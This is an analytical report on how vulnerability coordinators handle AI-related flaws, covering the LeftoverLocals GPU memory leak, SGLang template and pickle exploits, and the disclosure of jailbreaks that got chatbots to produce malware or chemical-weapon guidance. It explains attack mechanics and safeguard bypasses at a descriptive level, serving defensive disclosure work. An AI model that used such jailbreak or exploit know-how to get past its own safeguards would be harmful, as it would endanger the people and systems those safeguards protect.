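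More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, held on 30 July 2026. In live polling, 49% of participants said they worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE IDs. Participants reported a sharp rise in workload, which many thought they couldn't sustain, and only limited relief from automation. Some said reports had increased tenfold or more, while a minority had noticed no meaningful change. The organisers treated the poll as a trial run, and people who sign up for such a forum are probably busier with AI reports than most, so the tenfold figure is best treated as anecdotal.

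Participants also said that obviously careless AI-written reports were disappearing, because even the wrong ones now looked professional, so analysts can no longer dismiss a bad report at a glance. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a filter called MINT, which checks whether the files and other items a report mentions exist. That should help with invented code bugs, but a jailbreak report may not mention any files.

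CNAs of last resort assign IDs when no other CNA's scope covers a product, but it may be unclear who should assign the ID when AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects or in components embedded in other products. These CNAs rely on suppliers to confirm the technical details, which overloaded suppliers may not do in time. A supplier that is too busy to reply also looks unresponsive in the SSVC tree, which makes a decision to coordinate more likely just when coordinators are busiest too.

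### Letting AI companies assign IDs

The CVE Program expects that leading AI companies may find vulnerabilities faster than its existing processes can handle them. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let some of these companies assign IDs for flaws in other suppliers' products. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review.

A participating company must have a person validate its findings, provide reproducible evidence, and check for duplicates. It can't assign an ID if the supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. When it contacts a supplier, it must explain that the supplier can choose any CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA and no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the company can assign the ID and publish the record itself.

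Three days is very short for a volunteer who maintains software at weekends. The pilot offers some protection by requiring participants to have a documented disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws and to notify suppliers before publication. Participants should also propose a fix where feasible. The pilot could reduce the workload of the CNAs of last resort, but suppliers would still have to deal with the reports.

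The pilot is unlikely to help much with jailbreaks. Participants have to identify the product by a repository or download and give the most useful information they can about affected versions, but a hosted chatbot may have no download or released versions. The CVE Program also recommends that participants use language models to attempt SSVC analyses, but these are meant to help people who use CVE records decide what to fix, so a coordinator would still have to decide for itself whether to take a case.

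### Less detail in the national database

Even after a flaw has an ID, its record may wait for further work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores, weakness labels and lists of affected products to CVE records. NIST calls this enrichment and used to try to enrich every record. NIST (2026) abandoned that goal on 15 April 2026, citing a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its staff couldn't keep up, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

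Under *CVEs and the NVD Process*, NIST now limits enrichment to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software, such as programs with elevated privileges or direct access to computing resources. Other records stay in the database with no date set for enrichment, though anyone can request it by email. NIST moved its backlog from before March 2026 into this unscheduled category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one.

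The criteria don't mention AI, but they could favour infrastructure flaws. An inference server with direct access to computing resources might well count as critical software. A chatbot with few privileges might qualify only if a federal agency uses it or attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Because fewer records get a second check, more errors like the wrong weakness label on the IBM i record may also go uncorrected.

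### What Project Glasswing did to the numbers

The forum's anecdotes don't show how much of the growth is due to AI rather than other causes. Project Glasswing offers better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding software flaws than public models at the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded from the project, from October 2025 to September 2026. Published vulnerabilities in the Glasswing firms' products rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month.

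The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was about 40% and statistically less certain. That comparison ends in May 2026, before the largest rise in disclosures, and the non-Chinese firms could use public US models that the Chinese firms couldn't. Epoch AI (2026) counted CVEs at 21 notable organisations and considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the recent spike, but not necessarily all of it.

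Coordinators can't assume that reports of AI-found flaws will be trivial or quick to check. In Mosk's main comparison, disclosures of flaws that a computer can confirm automatically, for example by making a program crash, rose by roughly 130%. Disclosures of complex weaknesses, such as missing permission checks and broken login systems, rose by roughly 105%, a similar amount given the uncertainty in both estimates. No automatic test can confirm a complex weakness, because someone has to understand how the software should behave. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%.

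Mosk found no sign that vendors had become slower to fix flaws, but could measure this only for flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Many more reports may be on the way. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

Mosk found that outside researchers also changed where they looked. After the project started, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports about other vendors' products rose to roughly 2.5 times their earlier level. If some of those vendors have smaller security teams, researchers who find flaws in their products may be more likely to need a coordinator.

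### Do code bugs push jailbreaks down the queue?

No source measures whether they do. The forum's poll covered workload in general, NIST counts CVE records, and Mosk's data contain only published vulnerabilities. None of these figures would show the delay if a coordinator left a jailbreak report unread for three months and then declined it.

The SSVC tree makes such displacement plausible. Suppose an AI tool finds a bug that lets attackers run code remotely in a small library whose only maintainer doesn't answer the finder. The report is credible and unpublished. Its utility is rated at least "efficient", because CERT/CC expects analysts to treat remote code execution as automatable. Even with minimal public safety impact, the outcome is "coordinate". For a jailbreak with the same utility rating and minimal public safety impact that affects five active developers, the outcome is "decline".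 A few hundred library bugs could fill the analysts' time even if nobody had decided that jailbreaks matter less.

Analysts with a backlog may also prefer cases they can close quickly. They can often reproduce a crash in minutes, but they have to test a jailbreak repeatedly on several models and discuss what "concentrated" value means for a chatbot.

On the other hand, many machine-found bugs will never reach a coordinator, because a firm that finds a flaw in its own product can usually fix it without outside help. In Mosk's study, the average Glasswing firm went from publishing about four internally found vulnerabilities a month to 32. If such a bug does reach a coordinator and has a single, active supplier, the tree never leads to a decision to coordinate it. A super effective jailbreak that works on several developers' models would take priority over it.

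Displacement therefore seems most likely at coordinators that handle many abandoned or poorly staffed open-source projects. CERT/CC could look for it in the records of VINCE, its case platform, by comparing how long each kind of report waited for an analyst before and after April 2026. The comparison would have to include declined reports, since neglected jailbreaks would probably be among them.

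## Coordinating an infrastructure flaw: a GPU memory leak and an inference server

After accepting a report of an infrastructure flaw, a coordinator has to confirm the cause, reach whoever can fix the flaw, agree on a publication date, and publish. CERT/CC has done this for a memory leak in several manufacturers' graphics chips and for a series of bugs in SGLang, an open-source inference server. Most of the chip makers responded. CERT/CC published five notes about SGLang between March and July 2026, and the maintainers had not replied by the time each note was first published.

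### How LeftoverLocals exposed a chatbot's answers

The chip flaw is called LeftoverLocals, and its identifiers are CVE-2023-4969 and VU#446598. Tyler Sorensen discovered it while working for the security company Trail of Bits.

A GPU consists of many compute units, each with a small, fast store called local memory. Programs copy numbers they expect to reuse into local memory, because fetching them from the GPU's main memory each time would be slower. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes (KB) of local memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes (MB) in total.

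Applications send work to a GPU as short programs called kernels, which do things like multiply two tables of numbers. The GPU generally finishes one kernel before starting the next, which may belong to a different user. According to Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), some chips did not clear local memory between kernels, so a new kernel could read data the previous one had left there.

Sorensen tested for this with two programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known value, such as 123, and the other repeatedly copied out whatever that memory held. If the 123s appeared in the copy, the device was vulnerable. The copying kernel can be less than 10 lines long and usually needs no special privileges.

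Language models use local memory heavily, so the leftovers can include parts of a conversation. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on the Radeon card with a model of about 7 billion weights, running in the open-source program llama.cpp. The attacking program could copy about 5.5 MB per GPU invocation, or about 181 MB per query over the model's roughly 33 layers.

The attacker first collects fragments of the model's weights, about 80 MB across all the layers. That is too little to rebuild the model, but Trail of Bits assumed it would be enough to recognise a publicly available one, which the attacker could then download in full.

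Next the attacker waits for the model's last layer, which multiplies a table of weights (about 128 MB) by a short list of numbers (about 4 KB) that the earlier layers have calculated from the user's text. The table is too big to steal, but the attacker has already downloaded a copy. The list fits in local memory, where the attacking program can recognise it as 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side. The attacker then repeats the multiplication and gets the same next piece of text as the victim.

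The stolen answer was easy to read despite some repeated, missing or wrong words. In one place the attacker got "Facebook", which was wrong but resembled other company names in the answer.

Trail of Bits made the demonstration easier by replacing llama.cpp's own multiplication routine with one that followed more usual GPU practice, although it believed a more complicated attack would work on the original. The attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine while the model is working. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users and between containers, which are supposed to keep programs apart. It thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs in a vulnerable way, but had no conclusive evidence. Web pages did not seem able to exploit the flaw, because WebGPU, the browser technology that would give them access to local memory, clears that memory first.

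### Seven chip makers and a 130-day embargo

Trail of Bits reported the leak to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. On 11 September, CERT/CC acknowledged the report, started contacting vendors and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the case that week. By 22 September it had also reached the Khronos Group, which maintains the OpenCL and Vulkan standards for programming GPUs. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined later. In November, vendors asked for more time, and Trail of Bits extended the embargo to 16 January 2024.

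CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default publication date 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, which in this case was 23 October. CERT/CC's preliminary date gave vendors about twice as long, and the embargo eventually lasted 130 days. The policy allows exceptions, including for problems that require changes to an established standard. This case may have qualified, since Trail of Bits blamed vague GPU specifications for part of the problem. A simpler explanation for the delay is that seven chip makers were unlikely to test their products and prepare updates in six weeks.

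The makers' positions at publication were as follows.

| Manufacturer | Answer | Status in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Acknowledged the case on 14 September | Devices still vulnerable; AMD was investigating possible mitigations |
| Apple | First responded on 13 January | A17 and M3 chips fixed; an older iPad Air appeared fixed, but an M2 MacBook Air did not |
| Qualcomm | Acknowledged the case on 15 September | Firmware 2.07 fixed some devices; others may have remained vulnerable |
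| Imagination | Released a fix for customers in December | Some GPUs affected; driver kit 23.3 contained the fix |
| NVIDIA | Replied on 29 September | Not affected |
| Arm | Reviewed the test results | Not affected |
| Intel | Did not respond | No leak in Trail of Bits' tests |

Several of these answers came in the final week. Trail of Bits learned about Qualcomm's patch on 11 January and Apple's fixes on 13 January. A day later, Google told it that some Imagination GPUs leaked, although Trail of Bits had found no leak on the Imagination device it tested. If CERT/CC had published on 11 December, much of this information would have been missing. But the vendors might have answered sooner if they had expected an earlier deadline.

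Everyone at least agreed that the GPU or its driver has to clear local memory after each kernel, before another kernel can start. Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers, already cleared the memory on AMD GPUs, but it used a separate kernel to do so, and an attacker's kernel could run before that one. Application developers could add instructions to overwrite their own leftover data with zeros. This is hard because a compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) may remove those instructions as unnecessary, and much of the code is in libraries that the developers didn't write.

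CERT/CC's *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak* advised users to install their vendors' updates and developers to review how their applications handle private data. Google planned to release versions of ChromeOS with mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs on the day of publication. Some laptop owners could therefore get protection from Google while AMD was still deciding what to do.

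The case documents don't establish that every affected device now has a fix. CERT/CC last revised its note on 17 January 2024, one day after publishing it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) gave the same vendor positions on 1 February, with AMD still investigating and the M2 MacBook Air still apparently vulnerable. The documents confirm fixes only for Apple's A17 and M3 chips, some Qualcomm devices and Imagination's driver kit. Owners of other affected devices have to check the manufacturers' bulletins for later updates.

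### A program inside a model file

SGLang runs models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The five CERT/CC notes about SGLang cover 14 flaws. One note, VU#915947, published on 20 April 2026, concerns a template inside a model file.

Before a language model can reply in a conversation, software has to arrange the messages in the layout the model learned in training, with markers showing who wrote each one. Layouts differ between models, so developers often include a template in the model file. SGLang fills in these templates with Jinja, a widely used Python library.

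A Jinja template can contain blanks to fill in and small expressions that, for instance, repeat a layout for every message. If the software doesn't restrict these expressions, an attacker can write one that starts from a harmless-looking object, follows its internal links to the rest of Python, and runs an operating-system command. Jinja provides a sandbox, a restricted mode that blocks access to private and internal attributes by default. SGLang didn't use the sandbox in its reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance to a query.

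An attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-5760, by publishing a model file with a malicious template and waiting for someone to load it in SGLang. The next reranking request, even a legitimate one, would make SGLang fill in the template and run the attacker's code. CERT/CC identified the function that created the unrestricted Jinja environment and recommended replacing it with `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, Jinja's stricter sandbox.

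This is still a software case, although the attack arrives in a model file. SGLang runs the malicious template while preparing text for the model. The attack works even if the weights are untouched or filled with random numbers, so retraining the model wouldn't help. Running templates in the sandbox blocks this route for every model file. A website that hosts models could delete the malicious file, but the attacker could upload another under a different name.

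The malicious template must contain a particular sentence about answering only "yes" or "no", which an analyst could mistake for the trigger phrase in a poisoned model. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* explains that SGLang looks for that sentence to decide whether to use its code for a certain type of Qwen model, and the faulty function is in that code. The sentence therefore activates an ordinary branch in a program, not something hidden in the weights.

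Other projects had this problem before SGLang. The Hacker News (2026) puts the SGLang flaw in the same class as CVE-2024-34359, a critical vulnerability, since fixed, in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The vLLM inference server fixed a flaw in the same area, CVE-2025-61620, in late 2025. The vLLM flaw's effects were probably less serious, since its severity score was 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.7 for llama-cpp-python and 9.8 for SGLang. Each project needed its own fix because each had its own code for handling templates. After one such report, a coordinator has good reason to ask the maintainers of similar software whether they use the sandbox.

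The 9.8 rating for SGLang, which CISA supplied in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), also deserves some caution. It assumes that an attack needs no action by the victim, but someone has to load the attacker's model first. A company that only uses models it has checked is at much lower risk than the rating indicates.

### Messages that run when opened

Most of the other SGLang notes involve pickle, a Python format for saving objects and sending them between programs. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object, a process called deserialisation. These instructions can make Python call any available function, including one that runs operating-system commands, so opening an attacker's pickle is enough to run the attacker's code. The receiving program can't check the object first, because that code runs while Python is rebuilding it.

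Parts of SGLang used Python's pickle format to send each other messages over a network. In CVE-2026-3059, the receiving part accepted connections from any machine that could reach it and unpickled messages without authenticating the sender, so an attacker could take over the server with a single message. The flaw affected only installations with SGLang's features for generating images and other media enabled, not standard text-only ones.

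SGLang could repair this kind of bug by using a format such as JSON or msgpack, which carries data without instructions to call functions. It could also accept messages only from its own machine, or require a secret key that proves who sent them. Orca Security, whose researcher Igor Stepansky reported the first group of flaws, counted more than 20 places where SGLang opened pickles unsafely, so repairing only one would leave the others vulnerable.

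That is roughly what happened. The 18 May note, VU#777338, describes another message channel that loaded pickled data and an optional feature that did the same with dill, a similar format. The note's third flaw let attackers write files anywhere the server had permission to, by putting `../` in an upload's filename to escape the intended folder. VU#326070, published on 16 July, describes another pickle flaw (CVE-2026-14890) in a system for running very large models.

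On 30 July, VU#281278 listed six more flaws. One lets attackers copy all of a model's weights from a server that has no access keys configured. Another reveals the server's keys. A third, CVE-2026-15976, affects how SGLang loads weights from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. SGLang can fall back to an unsafe loading method that runs a pickle hidden in the weights file, which gives attackers a second way to use a malicious model file against SGLang.

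### Publishing without an answer

The first SGLang case, VU#665416, shows how much work a coordinator may do for a silent vendor. Stepansky reported two flaws to the maintainers and CERT/CC on 4 February 2026. CERT/CC opened a case five days later, invited the maintainers to join it, and contacted them directly on 17 February. By 23 February, CERT/CC had assigned CVE IDs and was planning to ask CISA for help. Christopher Cullen, the CERT/CC analyst on the case, then wrote a possible patch, which the maintainers received through a private advisory on GitHub. Cullen also found a third flaw in a script for examining crashes, but the maintainers still didn't reply.

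Cullen's patch made the server accept messages only from its own machine by default, and Orca Security judged that this would stop remote attacks. The patch also introduced msgpack but kept pickle as a fallback for messages that msgpack couldn't read, so an attacker could still reach the fallback by sending a pickle. Orca Security considered this acceptable as a temporary measure, provided the server stayed closed to other machines.

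When a vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC's procedure is to try to warn downstream vendors, whose products contain the affected software, then send the original vendor a reminder and publish. In this case, it had agreed to publish on 26 March but published on 12 March, 36 days after the report. For VU#777338, it notified the maintainers on 2 April and published 46 days later, on a Monday, the day after the default period ended.

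Publishing an unfixed flaw also informs attackers, so the note has to give users a way to protect themselves. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) told them to keep SGLang off untrusted networks and restrict who could reach it. The July notes added that users could set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to "false" to reduce the use of pickle, and the last note also recommended disabling unused endpoints.

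This advice works better against the network flaws than against the malicious template. A firewall can keep an attacker's message away from the server, but a company that has loaded the bad model can trigger the template with its own request. For that flaw, the CERT/CC note's remedy was the change to SGLang's code, which skilled users could make in their own copies. Wiz also recommends loading models only from trusted sources.

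### What the maintainers did next

The maintainers were still active, although they didn't answer CERT/CC. One week after the first note appeared, zwang86 (2026) publicly proposed a repair on GitHub in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*. It would have passed all three kinds of vulnerable data through a filter that allowed some Python functions and blocked others. One maintainer asked whether the filter would slow SGLang down. The contributor measured an extra 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which the maintainer accepted as negligible.

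Another maintainer raised the more serious objection that attackers could get around such a filter however carefully the project wrote its lists. The contributor kept the filter only for the crash script, which was hard to exploit, and left the two network flaws for a later change. The maintainers merged the reduced version on 27 March. The objection proved well founded, as one of the six flaws in the 30 July note, CVE-2026-15969, bypasses the same filter elsewhere in SGLang.

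The discussion may also explain the project's priorities. The maintainer who had asked about speed thought the flaws were less severe than their CVE records suggested, because companies usually run inference servers on private, guarded networks. CERT/CC's advice to users relies on the same protection. But that protection is less reliable if the official instructions encourage users to expose their servers more widely. Antiproof, which reported the flaws in VU#777338, found that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide used a setting that accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces.

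After the merge, the CERT/CC coordinator joined the public discussion, thanked the contributors and asked for someone to represent SGLang in VINCE. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after a vulnerability or two becomes public without their involvement. Publication seems to have prompted some repairs from SGLang but no lasting contact. CERT/CC's later notes record no response or unsuccessful coordination.

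The fixes so far are uneven.

| Note | Published in 2026 | Flaws | Evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416 | 12 March | 3 | CERT/CC credits version 0.5.10 with fixing them |
| VU#915947 | 20 April | 1 | Version 0.5.11 contains the fix |
| VU#777338 | 18 May | 3 | None at publication; Snyk lists version 0.5.13 as still affected by one |
| VU#326070 | 16 July | 1 | None at publication; users could change a setting |
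| VU#281278 | 30 July | 6 | None at publication; Wiz lists five as unfixed |

The first row is not fully certain. On 7 April, CERT/CC revised its note to list version 0.5.10 as fixing all three flaws, but the only code change the note links to postponed the fixes for two of them. The maintainers may have fixed those two separately before the release. Operators who use the affected features would be wise to check the code or keep the network restrictions in place.

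According to Wiz, the maintainers merged the template repair on 29 April, nine days after publication. The listings for the later flaws from Wiz and Snyk, a security company that tracks vulnerable packages, are undated, so newer releases may have fixed more of them. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack. SGLang still used pickle by default at that time, and CERT/CC found the same default two weeks later.

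### The cases side by side

In both cases, analysts could establish the cause with a test that gave the same result each time. They could check whether Sorensen's 123s appeared in another program's memory, or whether an SGLang exploit ran a command. For SGLang, the finder could also point to the line of code responsible. That also made duplicates easy to recognise. Antiproof had independently found the message-channel flaw that Orca Security reported, and could see from the published details that it was the same bug.

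Finding who was responsible for fixing LeftoverLocals took more effort, because a fix might have to pass from a chip maker to a device maker and then to users. SGLang was a single project with a public code repository, but it proved harder to coordinate with than the chip industry. This fits the weight that SSVC gives to a supplier's failure to respond.

The affected products could be identified in both cases, but not always in a way that users could act on. Trail of Bits could list the devices it had tested, but other models from the same maker might behave differently. For the SGLang template flaw, CERT/CC's CVE record identified the affected software by a code revision, `8f3097e`, which is little help to someone who installed a numbered release. The National Vulnerability Database data in GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) are more useful because they list every version before 0.5.11 as affected.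 NIST analysed this record, but under its new limits operators can't count on it to analyse future ones.

The usual process suited both cases because someone could identify the cause, the owner, the affected products and a remedy. CERT/CC could write a patch for SGLang, which it could hardly have done for Apple's chips. But it could not force the maintainers to apply the patch or AMD to finish its investigation before the embargo ended.

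Coordinators also have to keep notes current after a vendor finally acts. CERT/CC last updated its note on the SGLang template on 27 April, and the maintainers merged the fix on 29 April. CERT/CC added a link to the fix to the CVE record that same day but has not removed the note's statement that no patch is available. An operator who reads only the note could run a vulnerable version for months without knowing that an upgrade would fix it.

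## Coordinating a model-behaviour flaw: where each step breaks down

Unlike the SGLang exploits, a jailbreak may not give the same result twice, and it can't be traced to a line of code. Suppose a coordinator has accepted the jailbreak report from the earlier comparison, in which one prompt gets chatbots from several developers to write malicious software. The finder has told the developers and kept the prompt private. The coordinator has to confirm the flaw, find everyone who could fix it, agree with them on what would count as a fix, and decide what to publish.

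### Confirming a flaw that comes and goes

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a working program on the next. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an analyst who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing a refusal.

The number of tries an analyst needs depends on the chance that all of them fail. At a success rate of 5%, each try fails with probability 0.95, so *n* independent tries all fail with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, that figure must be no higher than 0.05:

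0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The analyst therefore needs 59 tries. Ten tries would give only a 40% chance of seeing the jailbreak work, and 20 tries would give a 64% chance. If the jailbreak worked only 1% of the time, the analyst would need 299 tries.

Such low rates are realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often jailbreak attempts get past models' safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an analyst would need 52 and 213 tries, respectively. But the figures cover many different attacks, and a single prompt may work much more or less often.

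One success shows that the model can produce the program, but not how often it does. A finder who sends a single screenshot may have tried once or 100 times, so the coordinator should also ask how many attempts failed.

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same, but the developer of a hosted model can change its weights, the filters around it or its standing instructions without telling anyone. Suppose the finder succeeded in 10 of 50 tries on Monday and the analyst fails in all 50 on Friday. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the analyst can't tell whether the developer fixed the jailbreak, changed something unrelated, or applies stricter filters to the analyst's account. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* lists this lack of visibility as a general problem with AI systems, whose internal operation is often opaque even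 to their developers. The analyst also can't keep an old version of a hosted chatbot for later tests, as they could with SGLang.

The best substitute is a record of the date, the model's name and settings, the complete conversations, and how many attempts succeeded and failed. The coordinator can also ask the developer to repeat the test on a stored copy of the earlier model. This can establish that the jailbreak worked on a particular day, but not that it still works. Models with downloadable weights are easier to test because the analyst can keep a copy and control the settings.

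Someone also has to check whether the output is dangerous. If the output is malware, a specialist can run it on an isolated computer, but few coordinators employ anyone who could assess instructions for a chemical weapon. Testing also carries some legal risk. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that trying to obtain harmful output violates developers' usage policies. Developers' promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers may not apply, because they often exclude jailbreaks.

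### Finding everyone who could fix it

The same prompt can work on several separately trained models, even though they may share no component, and the coordinator can't predict which ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave leads, reported testing the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. Getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

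The coordinator therefore has to test each model separately. At 59 tries per model, eight models would require 472 conversations, and someone would have to judge any resulting programs.

Other companies build products on these models, and a customer may not know which model a product uses. The company may have added a filter that blocks the prompt, or instructions that unintentionally make the prompt more effective. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recommends that such companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose which models they use and tell finders where to report. Until more companies do this, the most practical course for a coordinator is to contact the model developers first and ask them to warn their business customers. This can still miss products that depend on an older version of a model, which CERT/CC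 warns may be hard to update.

Duplicates are also hard to identify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined public techniques to find tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. A coordinator who received 100 such prompts could count them as 100 flaws or as one. Under the CVE rules, problems that a vendor could fix independently should have separate IDs, but it may be unclear whether one change would stop all 100 prompts until a developer tries it.

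Developers can share this information privately under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brokered among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, a coordinator can't safely assume that telling one member will alert the others.

### Getting developers to accept the report

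The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks mentioned earlier comes from Piao and colleagues, who examined the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025 and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Each acceptance rate covers only the policies that mention that kind of flaw, so some are based on very few cases.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
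|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a conventional security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but the counts of one in scope and six out of scope give 14%. If two vendors changed their policies on jailbreaks, the rate for jailbreaks would rise from 27% to 45%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still large, which suggests that vendors are more willing to accept a report that describes a familiar security harm than one that names a jailbreak.

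A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor had such a policy but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Of the vendors that excluded AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five said that finders couldn't reproduce the results consistently. One of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That is true of the malware example if only effects on Google's servers count, but the malware could later harm someone who has never used the chatbot.

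A coordinator can answer some of these objections with evidence. Counts from repeated trials help show reproducibility, and a specialist's assessment of the program helps show impact. Some of the more receptive vendors waive their exclusions for demonstrable harm or a strong demonstration. But better evidence that the behaviour occurs won't help much if the vendor considers it acceptable.

Reporters can also use a separate safety channel. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that excluded AI issues from their vulnerability programmes but accepted them through another route, such as a form or email address, without a reward. Barton-Cooper tried such a route at SpaceXAI in October 2025, submitting redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also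 tried Google's feedback buttons, but could only report a single bad answer, not describe a method, and received no acknowledgement.

These are a few experiences from two people who campaign for better reporting, so we can't tell from them how often developers ignore reports. FAR.AI has had better access through its contacts at the companies, but Gleave found that although developers listened, they disputed severity, set their own timetables and didn't guarantee any action. A coordinator with good contacts can probably get a jailbreak report read, but may not be able to negotiate a deadline the way CERT/CC did with the chip makers.

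### Safety bounties and their conditions

A few developers invite jailbreak reports through safety bounties, which reward people for getting past a model's safeguards. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Finders had to be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they couldn't see the criteria the companies used to grade their reports.

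Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms leave unclear whether a finder may tell a second developer whose model has the same flaw. The finder might also be unable to tell a coordinator. It therefore makes sense for a coordinator to ask early whether the finder has signed anything, and for finders whose jailbreak affects several developers to read the terms before submitting it.

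The malware example could go to a different Anthropic programme, which covers cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 and is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a report through the vulnerability-reporting platform HackerOne without signing an NDA. Anthropic does not pay finders, but they can report the same jailbreak to other developers and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

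Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the open one followed a dispute with the US government over Fable 5. But chemical and biological findings may also need more secrecy, since defenders can't patch people the way they patch computers. That would justify restricting the dangerous details, but it's harder to see why it would justify a permanent ban on mentioning that a resolved jailbreak existed.

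In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute cautiously supported programmes for disclosing ways around AI safeguards. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that a programme wouldn't make a model safe by itself. The advice on tracking and reproduction would help with the validation problems described above, but it is addressed to developers, who can still refuse a coordinator's report.

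### Scoring the severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard measure of severity and rates flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit a flaw, and on how much the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems.

The malware example involves none of that damage, so an analyst who applies CVSS literally would score it 0. An analyst who counts the forbidden text as a leak of confidential information could get a score close to 9. Neither score reflects how capable the malicious program is, or how many other dangerous tasks the same prompt can get the model to perform.

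The lack of an agreed measure had consequences in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to help find and exploit software flaws. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic's own tests then found that several weaker models could reproduce the results. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and began working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

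Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026. It scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Part of the score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers well beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
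| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

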